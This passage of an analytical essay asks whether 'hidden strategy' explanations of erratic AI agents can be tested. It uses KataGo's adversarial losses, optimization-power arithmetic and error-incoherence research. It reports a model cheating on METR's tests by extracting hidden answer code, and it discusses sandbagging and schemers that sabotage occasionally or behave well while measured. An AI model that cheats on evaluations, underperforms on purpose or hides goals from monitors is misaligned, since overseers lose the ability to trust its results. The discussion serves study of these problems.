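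They adapt another example from the economist Amartya Sen. A party guest takes an apple from a tray of several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange when the tray holds one apple and several oranges. He seems to prefer apples to oranges and also oranges to apples. But taking the last apple would be rude, so it's a different option from taking one of several.

Endlessly many features of a choice might matter to the person making it. If a shopper's choices look inconsistent, he may be inconsistent, or the observer may have misdescribed his options. Even if the description was wrong, he might still be inconsistent under the right one. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that choices observed in an environment the observer doesn't control can never show whether a person is consistent. They reach Boland's conclusion even though they reject his argument for it.

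Boland's defenders should be uncomfortable with this protection, because the same reasoning prevents anyone from verifying the hypothesis, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out. A man could shop consistently all his life, and some other description of his options might still reveal an inconsistency. If the economist won't let any purchase count against the hypothesis, he can't cite the purchases that fit it as evidence for it. Criticizing the protected version may be futile, but critics can reasonably ask for a narrower one, such as the claim that people maximize a function of baskets in which more is always better. The man with the tea and coffee is a counterexample to that claim.

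### Good and bad rescues

Scientists outside economics also protect their hypotheses by revising something else. According to the Duhem-Quine thesis, scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation, because they also rely on auxiliary assumptions. *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions* (Melitz, 1965) describes these as assumptions about the environment in which the test takes place. If the prediction fails, scientists can't determine by logic alone whether the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption is false.

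A test of an AI agent relies on many such assumptions. Suppose a researcher thinks that an agent running a small online shop is trying to make money, and the agent then sells its entire stock at half price. It may have no consistent goal. But it may also have misread a price list, it may expect storage fees to rise next week, or the software that reports its sales may be broken. The researcher shouldn't give up the hypothesis before checking these other explanations.

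Even if no behavior can strictly refute the claim that an agent is coherent, many good scientific claims can't be strictly refuted either, which weakens the critics' case. Showing that a defender could save the claim by changing another assumption isn't enough. The critics also need a way to tell when such a change is justified.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging an assumption added to save a theory by whether it leads to new predictions, and whether any of them succeed. For example, in the 1840s Uranus wasn't following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

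Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so Le Verrier tried again and proposed another planet closer to the sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. The second rescue failed, but it was still respectable, because astronomers knew where to look and could find out that it was wrong. If Le Verrier had said only that something somewhere was affecting Mercury, they would have had nowhere in particular to look and no way to show that he was mistaken.

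The explanation of the party guest's behavior does well by this standard. If he leaves the last apple out of politeness, he should take an apple when there are two. He should also take the last one when he is alone in the kitchen, or when his host mentions that there is another bowl next door. If he still refuses it, politeness probably wasn't the reason. "He must have some reason" is consistent with whatever he does in these cases, so we can't use it to predict what he will do.

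The agent that booked two flights and canceled both can be tested in the same way. A defender might suggest that it was holding seats while it waited for the fare to drop. If so, it should do this mostly on routes where cancellation is free and fares change quickly, and stop when the airline charges for cancellations. An evaluator could set up both situations on a simulated booking site. If the agent books and cancels just as often when each cancellation costs $200, this explanation is probably wrong. If the defender then suggests that the agent wants the airline to think demand is high, the defender should say what behavior we would expect to see.

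AI researchers have an advantage over economists here. Dasgupta and colleagues allow that an observer could refute a consistency requirement if he controlled every conceivable feature of the environment and knew that he did, but they doubt anyone could run such an experiment. A researcher can't quite control everything in an AI agent's environment either, but he can give the same agent the same files and instructions a hundred times and change one detail, which nobody can do with a person. If the defender thinks some neglected feature explains the agent's behavior, the researcher can often vary that feature and see whether the behavior changes.

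### From an untestable claim to a prediction of danger

Popper's distinction is also relevant to the inference from "nothing could count against this claim" to "this claim forecasts nothing". The claim that an agent has a hidden plan is like the claim that there is a black swan. An observer may never be able to refute it, but could confirm it by finding the plan. The critics therefore go too far if they call the claim meaningless or say that no evidence could bear on it.

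Critics are right, however, that the claim gives us no forecast. "The agent has some plan" is compatible with the agent buying a warehouse tomorrow, apologizing to its owner, or doing nothing. Similarly, if someone claims that some liquid dissolves a certain metal, we might never finish looking for it. But if they claim that there is such a liquid in the next room, we can test every liquid there. A defender can make the claim about the agent refutable in the same way, by limiting where or when evidence of a plan should appear.

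The prediction of danger needs a claim with this kind of content. As Shah pointed out, every possible behavior maximizes some utility function, so if maximizing any utility function were dangerous, every behavior would be dangerous. His twitching robot maximizes a utility function, but it has no use for extra energy and no reason to resist being switched off. Many people also worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. This worry makes sense for functions that get something broad wrong, such as whether people want their experiences to reflect reality. But if a function over entire histories is wrong only because it gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the error would lead only to a sore toe.

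The defender is therefore using two versions of the claim. To predict danger, he needs a version that limits which goals the agent could have, because only some goals give an agent a reason to seize resources. When the agent behaves erratically, he switches to a version so broad that no behavior conflicts with it. If he keeps the broad version, he has to give up the prediction of danger or find another argument for it.

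He may well have another argument, such as the pressure toward consistency that Grace defended against Shah. Someone might also expect developers to train AI systems to achieve results, because that is what customers pay for. Neither reason to expect coherence depends on reading a secret plan into every odd thing an AI system does, so the critics' five steps don't count against either.

A defender who has such an argument can use the hidden-strategy defense more modestly. Suppose a doctor has good reason to think that a drug lowers blood pressure, and one patient's pressure rises. She can suggest that he skipped his pills without abandoning her view of the drug. But she can't count him as a success, and if she gives the same explanation for the next forty patients whose pressure rises, she ought to check whether they took their pills. Similarly, a defender with independent reasons to expect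 coherent AI can suggest that one erratic agent has a hidden strategy. If he says this about every erratic agent without ever checking, he learns nothing from the agents, and his confidence in the prediction of danger has to come entirely from those other reasons.

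## Predicting results instead of moves

A defender can check a hidden-strategy explanation without knowing the agent's plan. If he knows what a competent agent wants, he can predict that the agent will get it, even if he can't predict any of its steps. An observer can then see whether the prediction was right.

### Surer of the result than of the moves

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will end up at the airport without knowing which way he will turn at the next corner. You would be just as confident if he lived across town and took different roads. You only need to know that he wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route, and knows the streets.

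You can make the same kind of prediction about an opponent who is much better than you. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Suppose you assign a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You would make the same forecast for both programs in any given position, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Your belief that Deep Blue is strong therefore lets you predict who will win, which you couldn't do from your move forecasts alone.

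If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect a worse result than you did before the move. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked a bad one by chance, and you should expect to win sooner. The hidden-strategy defense therefore implies a prediction that can be checked. If an agent's odd move is part of a good plan, the agent should go on to do better than the observer expected, and if the move was a blunder, it should do worse.

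A predictable result doesn't always show that there was a plan. Nobody can work out a pinball's path, but gravity still brings it to the hole at the bottom. Unlike a driver who takes another road when the police close one, the ball won't look for another way down if you board up the hole. It just comes to rest on the board. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) makes a related point about a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing, because "it always lands heads" already predicts everything it will do. Supposing a goal helps when disturbances make the steps hard to predict but leave the result easy to predict.

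### How unlikely the result was

Some results are better evidence of a plan than others. Yudkowsky measures this with optimization power, which depends on how unlikely it is that a result at least as good would have happened without the agent's efforts. If that probability is p, the optimization power in bits is

log₂(1/p).

Suppose the drive to the airport passes ten junctions and your friend can turn left or right at each. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes. Suppose also that a driver who chose at random would be equally likely to take any of them. If one route leads to the airport, p is 1/1,024 and getting there takes 10 bits. If 32 routes do, p is 1/32 and getting there takes 5 bits.

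The calculation requires a goal, and an observer could choose one after seeing the result. All 1,024 routes are equally unlikely, so if the car ends up at a tire warehouse, someone could say that your friend wanted to go there and credit him with 10 bits. Yudkowsky raises the same problem with thirty coin flips. Any sequence has about a one-in-a-billion chance of coming up, and perhaps some mind wanted exactly the one that did. He answers that the observer uses some of the evidence to infer the goal, which must then predict enough of the remaining evidence to justify supposing it. For example, if your friend likes tire warehouses, we should expect him to drive to one again tomorrow.

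The calculation also requires an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that "random tries" is not a rigorous notion. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) specifies a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The choice of default can change the answer greatly. For example, a car with nobody at the wheel would probably run off the road before the first junction, rather than take each of 1,024 routes with equal probability.

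Even with a good baseline, an unlikely success can be evidence against a skilled agent. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined knowing in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then count against there being an optimizer, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring by luck. Similarly, suppose a stranger claims to be a master archer and barely hits the edge of a distant target. The shot may be better than a random one, but a master would have hit the middle. The observer has to compare how likely the result is by luck with how likely it is if the supposed plan exists.

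### Two puzzling moments in AlphaGo's match

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It won the match 4–1, losing only game 4, as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* recalls. On move 37 of game 2, AlphaGo put a stone where a human professional would hardly ever have put one. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. In game 4, Lee played a surprising move 78 in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo lost after answering with a series of moves that also looked like mistakes.

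Suppose a defender had said of AlphaGo's odd moves in both game 2 and game 4 that the program saw further than the commentators. Most spectators could not have refuted him from the moves alone, but they could have checked his explanation against the results. It implies that AlphaGo would do well in both games, but AlphaGo won game 2 and lost game 4.

A single game is still weak evidence about a single move. AlphaGo won three of the other four games, so it might have won game 2 in spite of move 37. Suppose that it wins 90% of games in which its odd move is good, and 60% of games in which the move is a slip, because it is strong enough to recover from many slips. An observer who thinks the two explanations equally likely should raise his probability that the move was good to only 60% after a win, since

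0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

After a loss he should lower it to 20%, since

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

The loss changes his mind more than the win does, because a strong player wins most of its games anyway. A better test of move 37 would be to replay the game from that position hundreds of times, half with the move AlphaGo chose and half with the one the commentators expected, and compare how often AlphaGo wins with each.

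Repeated losses are much stronger evidence. On the same assumptions, each loss quadruples the odds that the strange play is a mistake. If the games are independent, ten losses that all follow the same kind of strange play multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

### KataGo's repeated losses

Researchers have produced many losses like this. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo whose neural network it could consult. It plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, but it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human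 players.

People can do this too. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

The team's findings make it hard to believe a defender who suggests that KataGo is losing on purpose. KataGo estimates its chances of winning as it plays and uses those estimates to choose its moves. In these games, its estimates were typically above 99% for most of the game, and often did not indicate a loss until one move before the adversary captured the ring. A program carrying out a plan to lose should not have estimated its chances of winning so high.

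KataGo also lost less often when it searched further ahead. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, 82% when it examined a million, and 72% when it examined ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. More search should help KataGo lose if losing is its aim, but it apparently prevented some of the losses, as we would expect if they are mistakes.

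KataGo also improved with practice against the trap. Beginning in December 2022, its developers started a small share of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. One of the retrained versions eventually won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. We would expect this if KataGo had been misjudging rings of stones and training partly corrected the misjudgment. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at a stronger setting, still by capturing rings.

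*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough attempt to fix the problem. The team tested versions of KataGo trained on more examples of the trap, put another version through nine rounds of training against a steadily improving adversary, and built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with new forms of the same trap. The nine-round version could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one trained with less than 5% as much computing power beat it 81% of the time. This adversary was less effective when its opponent searched further ahead.

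The weakness may well persist. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an August 2026 livestream in which the Go champion Ke Jie claimed that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing senselessly. His remark is much weaker evidence than a thousand recorded games.

These losses are strong evidence against a hidden strategy, but they don't show that KataGo lacks a consistent goal. It seems to try to win every game and to misjudge one kind of position badly. A prediction about results depends on assumptions about both the agent's goal and its competence, so when the prediction fails, we can't tell from that alone which assumption was wrong. The failure still counts against the hidden-strategy defense, because that defense assumes the agent has both the goal and the competence.

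They are also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's expectation that advanced agents will eliminate any mistake simple enough for a person to foresee. KataGo was far better at ordinary Go than any person, but it kept falling into a trap that a novice could learn to avoid. Yudkowsky could still answer that KataGo isn't optimized enough yet.

### A goal, a deadline and a baseline

Predictions about results are easy to test in Go because the rules define winning in advance, the game ends, and earlier games show how often a player of a given strength wins. Outside games, the person making the prediction has to name the goal beforehand, set a deadline, and estimate how often the agent would succeed by luck or by ordinary means.

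Choosing a baseline can be hard even in Go. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes a three-game match in July 2026 in which Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. At the start of the third game, one estimate gave him a 99% chance of winning. By that estimate, his win is worth only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits. But before the match, many experts had said that even one win would be a success.

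The two baselines probably describe different players. Programs like KataGo learn to estimate winning chances by playing against themselves, so a figure of 99% is probably the chance that a program would win from Shin's side. International Business Times reports that Shin's estimated chance also passed 99% in the first game, before he made a serious error and lost. To judge whether Shin did something remarkable, an observer should compare him with other people who have the same handicap.

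An AI agent's resources matter for the same reason. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. If an agent with a $10 million budget opens a profitable factory, the observer should ask how often an ordinary manager with the same budget would have done so.

The goal can matter even more than the baseline. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes as how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t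 measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts cheating as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. If it discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because discarding them leaves several of the most informative long tasks without any data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

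The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, though the model's behavior is the same in all three. Anyone predicting the model's results therefore has to say whether it is trying to solve the tasks as set or to get a high score. Stealing an answer is a failure under the first goal and a fairly competent success under the second. Either prediction is fair if made before the test, but a defender who waits for the results can make the model look more or less capable by choosing the goal that suits him.

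### Postponed deadlines and intended losses

A defender whose prediction fails can still say that the plan needs more time, and sometimes that is true. But extending the deadline makes the result more likely to happen by chance, so a later success is weaker evidence.

Suppose an AI agent runs one of ten similar shops, and a defender says that it has a plan to become the most profitable of the ten by the end of the quarter. If the shops are otherwise equal, it has a one in ten chance of coming first by luck, so coming first would be worth about 3.3 bits. It comes fourth, and he says that the plan will work next quarter. If he keeps doing this for a year, the chance that luck puts the shop first at least once is

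1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

provided that the quarters are independent. A first place somewhere in the year is worth only about 1.5 bits.

The missed deadline should also lower his confidence. Suppose he thought the shop had a 20% chance of missing first place in the first quarter if the agent had a real plan, and a 90% chance if it didn't. If he first thought the agent was as likely as not to have a plan, he should now put the probability at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. By Lakatos's standard he can still rescue the plan if the new deadline comes with a new prediction, such as that the agent will spend the next quarter buying up stock, but his confidence should stay lower while he waits for the result.

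He could avoid this by giving the agent ten years at the start. That would be honest, and ten years may be the right deadline for an ambitious plan. But he would then have no forecast for next year, so he couldn't use the plan as a reason to expect trouble by then.

He could also reply that the agent lost on purpose, and this too can be true. A pool hustler loses a few games at $5 each so that a stranger will agree to play him for $500. It would be wrong to assume he is trying to win every game, but someone who understands the hustle can predict roughly when he will stop losing.

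A defender who uses this explanation should be able to do the same. He has to say what larger gain the agent expects from losing, and when it will try to get it. He also has to give up the goal he first attributed to the agent, along with any evidence for that goal from the agent's earlier wins.

KataGo's losses don't look like a hustle. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from one game to the next. That copy couldn't detect that an opponent had become overconfident, and there was no later $500 game for it to win. To defend the hidden-strategy explanation, someone would have to find something that KataGo gained within each game by letting a very weak player capture its stones.

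An AI agent that remembers its earlier tests and knows what depends on them could have a reason to fail on purpose. A defender who thinks it has one should predict that it will improve when failing brings a large loss. An evaluator could test this by cutting the agent's budget every time it fails. If it keeps failing, the defender can say it is waiting for something more valuable than the budget. But each cut adds to the loss, so the defender has to propose a larger gain to explain the failures.

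## Measuring whether AI errors point in a consistent direction

An evaluator who runs the same test many times can compare the failures as well as count them. Hägele and colleagues based their measurement on the idea that a system pursuing the wrong goal keeps making the same kind of error, while a confused one does not. This lets an observer check some hidden-strategy explanations without guessing the agent's plan, but an agent that occasionally fails on purpose can look just like a confused one.

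### Bias and variance

Suppose a kitchen scale shows 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 grams for a bag of flour that weighs 1,000. On average it reads 20 grams too high, and the readings also differ from one another. Statisticians call the average miss the bias. The variance is the average squared distance between each reading and the average reading. Together they account for the average squared error:

error = bias² + variance.

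For this scale, the squared bias is 400 and the variance is about 67, so the error is about 467. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

The first scale's error-incoherence is about 14%. A second scale shows 980, 1,000 and 1,020 for the same bag. It is right on average, so its error-incoherence is 100%, even though its total error is only about 267. The measure describes the kind of error a system makes but does not reflect how much error there is.

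The same arithmetic works for a test that a model either passes or fails. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the target is 1. If the model fails a share q of its runs, then

error = q, bias² = q², variance = q(1 − q), error-incoherence = 1 − q.

More simply, error-incoherence is the chance that the model passes if we pick one of its failures at random and run that test again. This also holds for a large set of tests where the model always fails some and occasionally fails others.

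### The experiments

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. These models are now old, but a similar study from October 2026 included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

The team used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. It also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to repair real software, and questions about AI safety from a collection called the Model-Written Evals, though people wrote the ones the team chose. The safety questions ask a model, for example, how it would respond to being disconnected.

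For each GPQA or MMLU question, the team collected 30 answers, three with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before the question. It also asked each safety question 30 times and ran each software task 30 times, scoring every unit test separately. To check whether 30 was enough, the team collected 100 answers per question from o3-mini. The overall estimates settled at around 30 answers, although estimates for individual questions could still be off.

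The fifth experiment used no language. The team wrote a simple program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function, then trained small neural networks to imitate its steps. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team started each network from 4,096 different points and measured its distance from the bottom after 2,048 steps. The networks always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so the variance comes from different starting points instead of repeated runs.

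### Longer reasoning and larger models

In every experiment, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length of reasoning. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent.

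Even in this comparison, the pattern may come from the questions rather than the model. One critic on LessWrong suggested that a short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a given question, while a longer argument could plausibly support any of them. If so, the pattern would appear whichever model answered the questions.

Another LessWrong writer guessed that models fail on long tasks mostly because they lose track of something they read early on. If so, repeating the instruction just before the model acts should prevent many failures. The reminder should make little difference if the model remembers the instruction and is deliberately ignoring it, so an evaluator could use reminders to distinguish forgetting from strategy.

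Giving a model a larger reasoning budget is different from observing it on questions where it happens to reason for longer. Raising the budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. With 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias did not change. But an agent can't average over several attempts when its actions are irreversible, such as deleting a customer's files.

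The coherence claim is about capability, and the results on capability are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller ones' on the MMLU questions that needed the least reasoning, but less consistent on the questions that needed the most. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models from Meta were not less consistent than smaller ones on the questions that needed the most reasoning. Reasoning length predicted the inconsistency of errors better than model size did.

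In the bowl experiment, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. The team took this as a sign that a network learns what to aim for before it learns to pursue that aim reliably. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 LessWrong critique, replies that the small networks had bias because they were too weak to follow the path, not because they were heading for a different point. The critique also calls the Hot Mess paper's abstract selective for emphasizing the settings where larger models were more incoherent, when in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size.

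### How a better model can look less coherent

Under the formula for pass-or-fail tests, a model that fails a test nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 10% on that test, while a better model that fails once in ten has an error-incoherence of 90%. This is awkward because most people would call the better model more consistent, since it gives the same, correct result nine times out of ten.

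Multiple-choice questions work in a similar way. Imagine a model that answers questions with four options and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other three. Let p be the share of its answers that are right and s the chance that two of its answers agree. If we write each answer as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, the error is 2(1 − p) and the variance is 1 − s. As this imaginary model improves, its answers agree more often and its error-incoherence still goes up:

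| Right answers | Chance that two answers agree | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 81% | 93% |

This effect could explain some of the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions, where small models mostly guess and larger ones are right more often. It can't be the only influence, because error-incoherence fell on the easy questions even though accuracy rose there too. But because of this effect, a finding that larger models are more incoherent doesn't show that they contradict themselves more.

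Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, raise the same objection. They found cases in which the measure gives the opposite of the intuitive result. They also reanalyzed the original data and reported that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size.

Very long tasks cause a different problem. On pass-or-fail scoring, error-incoherence can't exceed the average success rate, because a random failure is more likely to come from a test that the model usually fails. So when tasks get so long that a model hardly ever succeeds, its error-incoherence has to drop. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) includes a group of tasks on which the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and finally 7%. The spread between runs was largest at the middle lengths, though there were only three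 runs at each length. Error-incoherence at the longest length could be no higher than about 7%, regardless of what the individual failures looked like.

That doesn't mean the models were pursuing some other goal on the longest tasks. If an AI causes a power plant meltdown on every run, once because it was reading poetry, once because it misread a gauge and once because it forgot which plant it was in, pass-or-fail scoring counts all of this as bias. Scoring that recorded what went wrong would show a great deal of variance.

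### Errors, targets and a change of name

The critique's main objection is that the paper defines "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense but then draws conclusions about incoherence in the everyday sense. In the critique's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as almost perfectly incoherent even though it makes hardly any errors. This incoherence wouldn't stop it from doing its job very reliably, whether the job is sorting mail or something terrible. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question, however, counts as perfectly coherent.

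One of the paper's researchers agreed about the broken model but defended the measure, saying it addresses a different question, which is what a model's failures look like. He argued that developers work hard to reduce the total number of errors, but nobody deliberately changes how those errors divide into bias and variance. He would also much rather face the model with tiny bias, because any unwanted goal it pursued would probably differ from one run to the next.

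Another of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher added that people might also use "coherence" to mean making few errors, or making errors that fit together within a single run. The team then revised its summary and paper to use the term "error-incoherence". In the summary, they replaced the statement "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with the narrower claim that scale doesn't imply that errors will be more coherent.

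Consistency within a run matters for the hidden-strategy defense. Suppose a trading agent tries to corner the market in copper in one run, tin in the next and coffee in a third, and pursues each scheme competently from start to finish. Its errors differ from run to run, so its error-incoherence is high. The agent lacks one consistent set of goals across runs, which counts against the coherence claim, but each run could still be dangerous.

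Measuring bias also requires a known target. An agent that deletes a test on every run is consistently wrong if the target is working software, but makes no error if the target is a high score. The variance is the same either way, because it depends only on how much the runs differ. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about hidden goals. For safety questions with open-ended answers, they measured only how much the answers differed in meaning, and found that these differences also generally grew with longer reasoning.

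They also split the bias into two gaps, one between what the model does and what training rewarded, and one between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They thought the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry that it would come to account for most of the error as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the badly chosen target more reliably. Their results therefore give little reassurance about models that learn to cheat because cheating scored well in training.

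### Would a schemer fail consistently?

The most important exchange for the hidden-strategy defense is about deceptive schemers, systems that conceal an unwanted goal and behave well until they benefit from stopping. According to the critique, the paper "basically assumes away" such systems, because in its opening figure misalignment corresponds to consistent bad outcomes, while inconsistent ones count as accidents. One of the researchers replied that a schemer fits easily into the framework because it reliably brings about one outcome that its developers don't want, so it appears as bias.

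A commenter who defended the paper added that a system good at achieving its goals usually has a best option, so it has no reason to choose at random unless random choice works at least as well. He mentioned an agent in a simple video game that had learned to run to the right, although its designers wanted it to collect a coin. When the coin is moved, the agent runs past it in the same way on every attempt.

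The reply is correct about an agent like that one, which never stops pursuing the wrong goal. It fails for a schemer that misbehaves only occasionally, as an invented example shows. An AI bookkeeper processes batches of invoices, and it deliberately ruins one batch in ten. A correct batch scores 1 and a ruined one scores 0, so

error = 0.10, bias² = 0.10² = 0.01, variance = 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

The bookkeeper's error-incoherence is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. All its failures were deliberate and served the same purpose, yet it gets the same score as a clumsy bookkeeper that ruins a tenth of its batches by accident. A saboteur that ruined nine batches in ten would score only 10%, so a schemer that sabotages less often is rated as more incoherent.

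Now suppose that somebody notices which batches go wrong. The bookkeeper ruins a batch whenever it contains an invoice from one particular supplier, which happens in a tenth of them. The evaluator can calculate bias and variance separately for the two kinds of batch and then average them:

| Batches | Share | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the supplier | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
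| Without the supplier | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The total error hasn't changed, but error-incoherence has fallen from 90% to zero because the errors that looked like noise were a consistent response to something the evaluator hadn't recorded.

Some of the published variance may have a similar source. The 30 answers to each GPQA and MMLU question came from prompts with ten different sets of worked examples. If one set reliably led a model to the same wrong answer, a calculation that pools all 30 answers would count that error as variance. Grouping the answers by example set would count it as bias instead. This would suggest only that the model was sensitive to its examples, not that it was scheming.

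The critique's author added in the comments that a schemer might behave perfectly for as long as anyone is measuring it. Its hidden goal would then add nothing to the error, so error-incoherence couldn't detect it. The evaluator would be measuring only the schemer's honest mistakes, which could be as incoherent as anyone else's.

### Finding the condition honestly

A defender could abuse the grouping step, because some condition will always separate the failures from the successes, just as some utility function will always fit an agent's behavior. If a system fails on runs 4, 17 and 26 out of 30, "the run number is 4, 17 or 26" separates them perfectly. Less contrived conditions can also fit by luck. There are 4,060 ways to choose three runs out of 30, so an unrelated feature present in three runs has a 1 in 4,060 chance of picking out exactly the three failures. An observer who checks several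 thousand such features (the hour, the file names, the length of the third paragraph) will probably find one that does.

He can deal with this by testing the condition on new runs. Say that the defender blames the supplier. The evaluator prepares six new batches that are alike except that three include the supplier's invoice. The defender should predict that the bookkeeper will ruin those three and no others. If it really fails at random one time in ten, the chance of that exact result is

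0.1³ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0007,

or about 1 in 1,400. Six runs are enough to turn a convenient story into a fairly serious hypothesis, or to embarrass the person who told it.

High error-incoherence is evidence against some hidden-strategy explanations but not others. If an agent starts thirty times from the same files and instructions and fails in thirty different ways, one fixed plan is a poor explanation, because the plan and the circumstances were the same each time. A defender of the hidden-strategy explanation can say that the agent was reacting to a detail that differed between runs, but should then name the detail. The defender can also say that the agent randomized on purpose, perhaps to feign incoherence. Randomizing is sometimes a good strategy, but a defender who relies on this reply can't also cite a pattern in the failures as evidence of a plan, because the reply assumes the failures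 have no pattern.

Finding a condition under which a model fails doesn't prove that there is a plan either. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used question templates in which only certain values change, and tested models on every possible value. The failures were concentrated on a small share of the values, and one-off slips mattered less when the researchers took more samples. The failures might have looked random if all the questions had been pooled, but grouping them by value showed that they were systematic. A model that fails on the number 168 probably just handles that input badly, much as KataGo misjudges rings of stones, and it would be very strange to infer a plan from those failures.

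*MortarBench* (2026) tests newer AI models as agents that process mortgage applications. It pairs each question with two sets of documents and checks whether a model that is wrong on the first set is also wrong on the second. One of Google's Gemini models was 10.7 times as likely to be wrong on the second set after an error on the first as after a correct answer. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from the model's false beliefs rather than from chance.

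The ratios show that errors tend to recur on the same questions, but they don't support "overwhelming majority" by themselves. If a model is wrong on the second set 5% of the time after a correct answer, a ratio of 10.7 means that it is wrong about 54% of the time after an error. It would then get nearly half of its failed questions right on the second try, which would still be a large random component. A mistaken rule for how lenders count overtime pay would also produce repeated errors just as well as a hidden plan to take the borrower's house.

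### Contradictions without a known target

Graham and colleagues tried to measure consistency without a target. They asked each model the same question 20 times and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. A model that takes the same position every time is consistent on that question, whether or not the position is correct.

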